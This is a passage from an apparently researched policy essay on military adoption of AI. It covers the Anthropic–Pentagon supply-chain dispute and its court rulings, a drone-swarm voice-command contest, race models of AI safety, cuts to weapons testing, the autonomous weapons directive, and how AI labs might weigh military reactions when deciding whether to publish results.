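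Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The arguments

Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the company based its limit on what it knew about how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would offer little protection, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

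US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can interpret or rewrite it. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" therefore lets the Pentagon decide how much a model may do by itself.

Hegseth's side held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier must not have a veto. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He later complained that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize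 the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical tool "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The sabotage argument is weak. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The worry about a veto is more reasonable, because a commander doesn't want to find out during a war that a planned use breaches a contract. That worry is a reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, but it doesn't justify making military suppliers stop using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

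The officials were arguing over who sets the limits on Claude's use, and they may have had no plan to let it choose targets.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
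| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin, district court | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| First order | March 26: temporarily blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied the company a fair process. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier but that the broad measures were "illegal and baseless". She also found the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview hard to reconcile with a fear that the company was a saboteur.

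The appeals court was much more deferential. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the legal database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The different laws explain only part of the disagreement with Lin, because the appeals court also found no constitutional violation.

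At the hearing in May, two of the judges focused on the technology itself. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion: "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." Anthropic had used much the same fact to argue that Claude shouldn't fight on its own. Katsas treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude altogether, although the other companies' models that replaced Claude are unpredictable too.

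On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google employees protested. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that this is not entirely true.

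### Commanding drones by voice

Four days after Hegseth's memo on AI contracts, the Pentagon opened a contest that connects chatbots to autonomous weapons more directly than anything in the 2025 agreements. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge offered up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct a group of uncrewed vehicles. DIU (2026), which runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for a layer that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted commanders to describe effects, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

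Companies had 12 days to apply. Those selected work with military operators through a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated. Michael promised that the companies that performed would move straight into follow-on contracts, so the contest, like the drone Gauntlets, is also a purchasing process.

The big laboratories took different positions on it:

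- xAI and its sister company SpaceX entered to work on the whole project, The Decoder reports.
- OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions. OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026) says this excludes flying the drones and controlling weapons.
- Google's entry was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
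- Anthropic submitted a proposal in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Google withdrew a year after deleting its pledge on weapons, so internal objections had continued without the written rule. Anthropic could enter and still refuse to let its model decide whom to kill, provided the model helped a person give orders to drones and that person picked the targets.

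How well that distinction holds depends on the order. If an operator says, "Send drone four to this grid reference and photograph the bridge," the model has little to decide. But if the order is "Keep vehicles off the bridge until dark," software has to work out which drones to send, what counts as a vehicle and how to stop it. A language model may do only the first part of that work, producing a structured instruction for other programs to act on, but any misreading would pass to every drone in the group. Donovan insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, which is hard when one person is directing dozens of machines.

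Ten months later, the contest was still unfinished. The Pentagon announced progress on November 19 and promised to publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement named no companies or purchases, so the public does not know whether a laboratory's model has reliably commanded a real swarm, or whether any of the swarms carried weapons.

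### Capability, lobbying and the race with China

The best evidence that visible capability mattered comes from 2023. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family as ChatGPT's, since 2020, and the Pentagon set up nothing like Task Force Lima in response. ChatGPT's model followed instructions better, but a larger change was that millions of people could see what such models did. The bans and the homemade chatbots also support this view, since they were responses to what staff had already found for themselves. The Pentagon would probably have set up some version of the task force anyway as the models improved, perhaps a year or two later.

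Company lobbying is easier to document than to link to a particular decision. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, though this covered all of the company's federal lobbying, not just defense. OpenAI loosened its rules on military use 17 months before its Pentagon agreement, and Google did so five months before its own, which suggests they wanted the business. But the task force had already recommended licensing the most advanced commercial models in 2024, and in 2026 the Pentagon pushed hardest, even threatening to compel a reluctant supplier. Lobbying may have affected which companies got agreements, and on what terms, more than whether the Pentagon wanted models.

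Both Google and the government have invoked a race with China. Hassabis and Manyika used a version of this argument to explain Google's new principles. They did so when the principles changed and had the authority to change them, so their explanation is good evidence of Google's motive by the standard applied to military documents. But Google also had a commercial reason, since its competitors were free to take contracts that its old rules made awkward. In the government, the task force justifies its work in its summary by citing a national security memorandum on keeping the American advantage in AI. The memorandum dates from October 2024, when the task force had been running for over a year, so it can't have prompted the work, though it may have protected the budget.

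The argument that democracies should be ahead in AI also doesn't settle what the terms should be, because people who accept it can still disagree completely about autonomous weapons. Google cited democratic leadership when it removed a limit. When Amodei refused to remove two limits, he wrote that AI can in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", which implies that it can also defend them.

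The clearest sign of ChatGPT's influence on the voice-command contest is the Pentagon's request for a way to direct a fleet in ordinary sentences, an idea that would occur to anyone who has used ChatGPT. However, DIU's announcement doesn't mention chatbots and gives the growing number of drones as the reason for the contest, and researchers had been trying to control robots by speech for decades.

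## Whether the demonstrations hastened risky deployment

All six demonstrations reached armed forces that already had plans or needs in the same area. A demonstration can still do harm if it gets a machine into service before anyone has tested it properly.

| Case | Staged conditions | Plans or needs that came before | Time from event to first system in use | Independent testing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
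| Driverless races, 2004–2007 | Prepared route, no enemy | Congress's one-third goal, Army robot projects | About 20 years, in small numbers | None for the Army's own system, canceled in 2011 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Fixed rules, whole board visible | PLA writing on intelligentized warfare | No known system | Not applicable |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Opponent's exact position known | Drone wingmen, described since 2009 | Over 6 years, none in combat units yet | Test flights and first missile shots so far |
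| Combat video and drone contests, 2020–2026 | Selected clips; no jamming in the first contest | Decision to buy in bulk | Under 6 months from first contest to deliveries | Soldiers flew the drones, but the buyers ran the contest |
| Hacking contests and results, 2016–2026 | Planted flaws, or nobody defending | More work than cyber staff could do | 9 months to trials of Mayhem; 12 days or less for Mythos | Tests of hacking skill, none published on military use |
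| Public chatbots, 2022 | Desk tasks, harmless mistakes | Project Maven, a Pentagon AI office | 1 to 2 years | Pentagon trials with limited methods |

AlphaGo and the winner of AlphaDogfight benefited most from artificial conditions, and neither has led to a system in a combat unit. Combat video, which showed a real war, and chatbots, which let the audience choose the tasks, led to quick results. Mayhem is an exception, because it went from a heavily staged contest to military trials in nine months. But the military used it to check its own software, where a mistake mostly wastes an analyst's time. On this evidence, armed forces did not rush the least proven machines into service.

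Cost and form explain how quickly the systems arrived better than the quality of the evidence does. Customers can copy software at once and factories can build small drones in months, but a jet takes years, roughly the order Horowitz's theory predicts. A program that arrives in 12 days leaves testers only 12 days to find its faults, compared with six years for a jet that takes that long to arrive.

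The times in the table don't measure the demonstration effect, because some of these systems might have arrived just as soon anyway.

### Displays that changed little

Six well-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember a demonstration partly for what came after it. Other demonstrations drew plenty of attention but changed little in the armed forces.

In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots, many of them humanoid, to the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California. DARPA had started the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each robot had an hour to complete tasks including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. A South Korean team won the $2 million first prize in under 45 minutes, but the public mostly remembers the videos of robots falling over. The contest led to no known military order for humanoid robots.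 As with the driverless races, civilian companies benefited first. Gill Pratt, who had run the contest for DARPA, left to head Toyota's new research institute.

AI victories at video games should have impressed officers more than those at Go did, because video game players act at the same time and can't see everything the enemy is doing. In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, which had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to none. That April, an OpenAI program beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team game, though with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters available. Military research followed, but no fielded system is known to have resulted. DARPA started a small program called Gamebreaker in 2020 to see whether AI could find ways to unbalance games, including wargames. US Army researchers have used a modified StarCraft II to test software that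 drafts battle plans.

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, is a counterexample. It beat four leading professionals in January 2017. The next year, a company founded by one of its creators, Tuomas Sandholm, got a military contract worth up to $10 million. Poker has hidden cards and bluffing, so a buyer could reasonably find it more relevant to war than Go.

With these cases added, a famous victory looks like a poor predictor of a large purchase. The sample may also miss purchases that followed no public victory. Companies often show machines to officers in private, and if those demonstrations sell untested equipment, outsiders may never hear of them.

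### Generalizing from a staged task

A demonstration could do harm most simply if an officer saw a machine succeed under easy conditions, ordered it for hard ones, and sent it to a unit before anyone discovered that it performs worse in them. Parts of this sequence appear in the six cases, but there is no documented example of the whole sequence.

The Army hoped for more from off-road driving software than the technology could deliver, but a test in 2024 exposed the problem before any large purchase. Reading too much into a demonstration can also delay autonomy, as may have happened in 2011, when the Army's experts compared its navigation system with Google's car.

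The drone Gauntlets are the demonstrations most likely to hasten risky deployment, because a few weeks on a range lead directly to orders for thousands of drones. A range with a few kinds of target can't show how often target-recognition software would mistake a tractor for a military truck.

Outsiders might not notice if a demonstration had already hastened a risky deployment. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, observe that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how much targeting a weapon does by itself and whether anybody has used its autonomous modes in combat. They add that the human "in the loop" can now be someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing. The lack of a documented example is therefore only moderately reassuring.

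### Reacting to a rival's display

Armed forces clearly react to what others show. PLA researchers followed the Pentagon's Third Offset, Hicks justified Replicator by pointing to China's numbers, and the American LUCAS drone is a copy of an Iranian one. But armed forces can react without being careless, and the argument that reacting makes them careless comes mostly from mathematical models of races.

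Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- Chance gives each team a capability *c*, anywhere from 0 to a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
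- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). Increasing *μ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, always lowers the risk. Greater enmity raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too.

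The effect of information is easiest to see with two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Close race: capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Uneven race: capabilities 1.8 and 0.6 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

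A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance to about 55 percent but ruin a tenth of its wins, so the team would gain nothing.

In this example, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so stronger teams take fewer risks than weaker ones. In the close race, the stronger team sets its safety level at 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

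When both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. In the close race the gap is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the other team could beat that with a safety level of almost 0.2. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the other team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. In the uneven race the gap is more than 1, so the leader can be completely safe and still win. Three-quarters of all possible pairs are less than 1 apart, which is why the average is worse than under secrecy.

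Armstrong and his coauthors state in their abstract that danger rises the more teams know about each other, but their formulas don't always support this. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know each other's. They acknowledge such exceptions in their discussion, and only their finding that complete ignorance is safest always holds.

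Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins, because real research involves luck. They give the first of two states a chance of winning equal to exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *k* is a state's score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

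The effect of openness depends on *m*. In the main illustration, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Whatever the value of *m*, openness shows some rivals that they are far apart and needn't hurry, and shows others that they are nearly level. When *m* is high, small leads decide the race, and nearly level rivals sacrifice almost all their safety. When *m* is low, luck matters more, and giving up a little safety improves a rival's chance of winning only slightly, so nearly level rivals quickly become careful again. Under secrecy, weak states keep taking risks with safety for longer, and luck sometimes lets them win.

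One of the paper's historical examples is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed the United States that it was in a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up a delayed satellite project. An American launch attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. According to the paper, however, the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

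The example of long-range missiles is closer to a staged demonstration. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but showed little to prove it. American planners believed they were far behind and hurried to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Both models assume that public knowledge is accurate. But a staged demonstration gives rivals a flattering and incomplete picture, so its effect may be closer to that of Khrushchev's boast than to that of accurate disclosure.

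A demonstration can also change what people believe about the race. Early in the Second World War, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. Once the bomb looked certain to work, the American government spent heavily and gave less weight to safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise risk in the same way. Their 2023 example, excitement about language models, is less convincing now, but the general point still holds.

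Neither model fits most of the six cases well. In both, a disaster harms every side equally, but a drone that hits the wrong truck mostly harms the people inside. Both also predict less danger when losing the race matters less, so Emery-Xu and his coauthors expect little corner-cutting in races for the next fighter jet or tank. The same reasoning would apply to the Air Force's drone wingmen. The models are more relevant to the laboratories' most capable systems, which many people think could give one side a decisive advantage.

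The evidence supports the claim that rivals' displays prompt spending, but does not yet show that they cause recklessness. Replicator's main failing, for example, was delivering far too few systems. Kempkey and colleagues consider it plausible that war will push armies to deploy AI too hastily, but they say this depends on how much safety measures actually reduce speed and capability, and on how strongly commanders prefer machines that behave predictably.

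### What militaries choose to show

Each military chooses which capabilities to reveal, so its rivals react to only a selection of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines capabilities that may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Navy needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost. But a secret weapon can't deter anyone, so keeping it hidden has a political drawback.

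They suggest weighing how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the enemy could counter it. A state should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter. Their example is an alleged American program from the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command systems, whose weak points the Soviets could have fixed fairly easily. A state can reveal a more ordinary capability to an enemy that adapts slowly. In 1983, for example, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures.

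Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, apply the same two considerations to long peacetime rivalries. A state can use deception to avoid choosing between concealing and revealing a weapon, at least for a while. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about how they worked. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may also show a weapon to make rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that total secrecy can make a weapon less effective even in war, because crews who never practice with it under realistic conditions will use it badly.

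A flaw in an enemy's software is among the clearest cases for concealment, because the enemy can patch it once it is revealed. The Air Force announced the X-62A's dogfights but kept the score secret, which resembles the compromise of showing an effect while hiding the details. DARPA's races and the laboratories' results don't follow this logic, because the people behind them also want talent, customers or scientific credit. A general studying a rival country therefore sees some displays meant to impress rivals and others meant for different audiences, and may misread either kind.

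### Shortening independent testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the Pentagon. Congress had created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. He argued that redundant work there was hindering rapid deployment and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

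Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a starting number of 126 and cites the same audit. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilians and then regained some. Ten of the 15 restored positions went to space and cyber work. The group for land and expeditionary warfare, which would presumably cover robot vehicles, had shrunk from 19 to five.

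The office oversaw 265 weapon programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with too many programs, some outside their expertise. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had halted a support contract. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These officials have an interest in the size of their office, but they are also best placed to know which checks it has stopped doing.

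The gap is widest in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and quick purchases, where autonomous systems are most likely to be. The testing staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. According to the letter, which quotes the audit, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. GAO had also found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow good practice, such as involving testers early. The Pentagon had acted on none of that audit's 13 recommendations by mid-August 2026, according to the letter.

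The demonstrations probably didn't cause these cuts. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention drones, AI or any contest. He signed it ten days before the executive order that led to the Drone Dominance Program and about nine months before the first Gauntlet. General impatience with slow purchasing better explains both the cuts and the contests. But the cuts probably made demonstrations more influential, because a buyer with less independent evidence has to rely more on what a contest or a company has shown.

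The Pentagon is creating another customer for autonomous weapons. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that Hegseth announced the command on September 30 as the military's 12th combatant command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

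Trials in 2025 exposed problems with drone boats. Reuters reported that a software fault stalled one boat during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix it, another company's drone boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing the captain into the sea. Software failures and human error both contributed. Each drone boat might have worked well in a demonstration by itself, because some of the problems arose when one company's vessel was combined with another company's control software.

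### The rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is a separate safeguard. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This definition covers a drone that searches an area and chooses which truck to attack, but not one that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked. The directive sets procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to stop them. Senior officials must also review some weapons.

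It is hard to tell how much this review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it. The deputy secretary can waive most parts of the review "in cases of urgent military need". After the January 2023 update, the Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any weapons. Congress has since required the defense secretary to report any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, lists the waiver policy among the notable AI provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

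On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon is therefore due to replace the 2023 rules, if it hasn't already.

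Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how the Pentagon would limit the danger to American and allied troops if a new version sped up fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a more basic problem, and favors an update over a complete rewrite. The definition matters for the drone contests because, if the new text treats target-recognition software as mere assistance to a pilot, thousands of drones could avoid the senior review without anyone signing a waiver.

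The rewrite came after the dispute with Anthropic and Hegseth's order on "any lawful use". No public demonstration is known to have prompted it. As with the testing office, officials who wanted faster deployment changed the rules directly.

### When a failure is public

Public failures can instead slow purchases and expose weak systems. After the drone-boat accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the control software. The first Gauntlet showed that most of the drones had short ranges, and the organizers then made range an entry requirement for the long-distance mission.

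But failure doesn't always slow funding. After every vehicle failed to finish DARPA's 2004 desert race, the Pentagon let the agency double the prize. The response seems to depend on the audience's purpose. A research agency sees a failure as a problem worth paying to solve, while a buyer who needs working boats sees a reason to wait. The robots that fell at DARPA's 2015 competition may have discouraged buyers in the same way, though few buyers existed for humanoid robots.

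A failure can have this effect only if people hear about it. Companies and program offices have a strong incentive to publicize successes, but the public learned of the drone-boat accidents from journalists. The testing office's unclassified annual reports used to regularly reveal problems with major weapons. According to the Office of Senator Warren, all of them had disappeared from the office's website by July 31, 2026. The members of Congress who signed the letter asked Hegseth to restore them.

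## How a laboratory should weigh military reactions when it publishes results

AI laboratories choose which results to make public, and militaries pay attention even to results that weren't meant for them, as China's People's Liberation Army did with AlphaGo.

Before a laboratory publishes a result, such as a model that can direct a group of drones, it has to estimate how much a public demonstration would increase military demand compared with saying nothing, and whether that increase would be good or bad. Whether it should have done the research and whether it should sell the model to a military are separate questions.

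Military demand prompted by a published result might be good. Driverless supply trucks could spare soldiers from roadside bombs, and Mayhem helped the Pentagon look for flaws in its own weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to handing a machine the decision to kill and wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, but he accepts other military AI. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he listed intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defense among its uses. More generally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) writes in *Information Hazards* that it is sometimes right to harm someone, as when the police use information to arrest a criminal. A country fighting off an invasion may be in a similar position. A laboratory that counts every military purchase as a harm will therefore withhold too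 much.

### The argument for restraint

The case for withholding a result, or for showing it more quietly, needs four claims to be true:

1. Public demonstrations change what militaries buy, or when they buy it.
2. This demonstration would do so.
3. The extra or earlier purchases would do more harm than good.
4. Restraint by this laboratory would prevent enough of that harm to justify what everyone else loses.

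The main objection to the first claim is that the demand already exists. Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* reports that in August 2026 the Senate was considering a bill to encourage autonomous military systems while trying to put guardrails on them. Senators did not need a laboratory's video to consider this. But a military that wants autonomy in general still has to decide what to buy first, and ChatGPT's release led the Pentagon to set up a task force, probably sooner than it otherwise would have.

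Even if demonstrations sometimes affect military demand, a laboratory may not be able to predict which of its own will. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Later that year, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. A laboratory can still do better than guess, because militaries have moved fastest on things that were cheap, easy to copy and useful for work they already couldn't keep up with. A model that finds software flaws can meet all three conditions. Go programs met none of them, so the many famous victories that led to no purchase are less reassuring for today's laboratories than they seem.

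The third claim, about harm, is the hardest to settle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make the world more violent even if they killed no more civilians than human soldiers do. A government finds it politically easier to start a war when fewer of its own people are at risk. A weaker enemy that can't inflict casualties on the battlefield may turn to terrorism, and war crimes are easier to hide when fewer people are present. This is a serious argument about machines that replace soldiers in combat, but it has little to do with software that checks code or plans deliveries. Nor do Simmons-Edler and colleagues favor secrecy. They want governments to regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets while leaving basic AI research alone, and they fear that military interest will bring censorship of civilian work. A spectacular demonstration could make such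 censorship more likely by convincing officials that the whole field is a weapons program.

People who want democracies to lead in AI may gain less than they expect from adoption by their own militaries. Bostrom argues that secrets may leak faster when one country is far ahead, so a leader that rushes to invent the next generation of weapons may end up no further ahead, with both sides holding more destructive weapons. A rival's officers can watch a public demonstration without waiting for a leak. The demonstration gives them the idea but not the product, so the laboratory's own country keeps some advantage until a rival builds or steals one.

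A military can often learn of a result without publication, as the National Security Agency may have done with Mythos Preview. If a laboratory tells only officials, it may leave military demand unchanged and mainly keep legislators, outside researchers and voters from finding out. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument for restraint, and a reason to consider how a laboratory publishes as well as whether it does.

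### "Someone else will show it soon"

Laboratories often have competitors close behind them. If a competitor would demonstrate the same capability in four months, publishing now can bring a military's response forward by about four months at most. In that case it would be unfair to blame the laboratory for everything that follows, but a competitor's timing is hard to estimate. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how quickly. Even afterward, as Solaiman and colleagues admit, it largely couldn't find out how far other groups had got in copying the model.

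A public demonstration can prompt competitors to start work by revealing that something is possible at all. Bostrom observes that the "mere demonstration" that a nuclear bomb can work makes it more likely that someone will set out to build another. A competitor that thought the thing impossible may not have started until the result showed that the effort could pay off, so the laboratory can't assume that it was only a few months behind. The laboratory therefore has to estimate how long others would take if it kept quiet, which is usually longer than they would take to copy a published result.

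Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say that researchers should disregard the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same result. They should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In a hypothetical case, five laboratories will reach the same result one month apart, and nobody else will reach it for two years. Each can truthfully say that its own publication makes at most a month's difference, but if all five reason this way, the result comes out two years earlier than if they had all held back.

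But their rule is a poor guide when other laboratories won't follow it. A laboratory that stays silent alone gives up the benefits of publishing and gains only one month. Anthropic addresses a similar problem with safety measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, so it makes some commitments conditional on what its competitors do. A laboratory could likewise promise to withhold a certain kind of demonstration result as long as the others do. This looks better to me than publishing regardless or holding back alone. Laboratories would have to tell each other about unpublished results, which Solaiman and colleagues recommended in 2019 but which every company has commercial reasons to avoid.

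### Information hazards

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The most obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that has already been published. An evocation hazard arises because a vivid presentation can have effects that dry prose doesn't.

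Attention is the most useful of these ideas for military demonstrations. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for effective ones, and public excitement narrows the search. A defense ministry faces much the same problem when it decides what to fund. AlphaGo made software for commanders much harder for the PLA to ignore, even though it gave the PLA no code and no new theory of war. DARPA's live coverage of AlphaDogfight is a good example of vividness. Engineers would have learned nearly as much from a table of the same scores, but it would have attracted far fewer viewers.

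Bostrom's catalog of information hazards doesn't estimate how common or serious each hazard is, and it deliberately excludes false information. That exclusion matters because a demonstration that is accurate in every detail can still mislead a buyer into thinking a machine is ready for war. The remedy is to publish more, especially about the test conditions, whereas the usual remedy for an information hazard is to publish less. Bostrom also warns that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

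### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps people who would protect against it. For each group, they consider whether its members would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also consider how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

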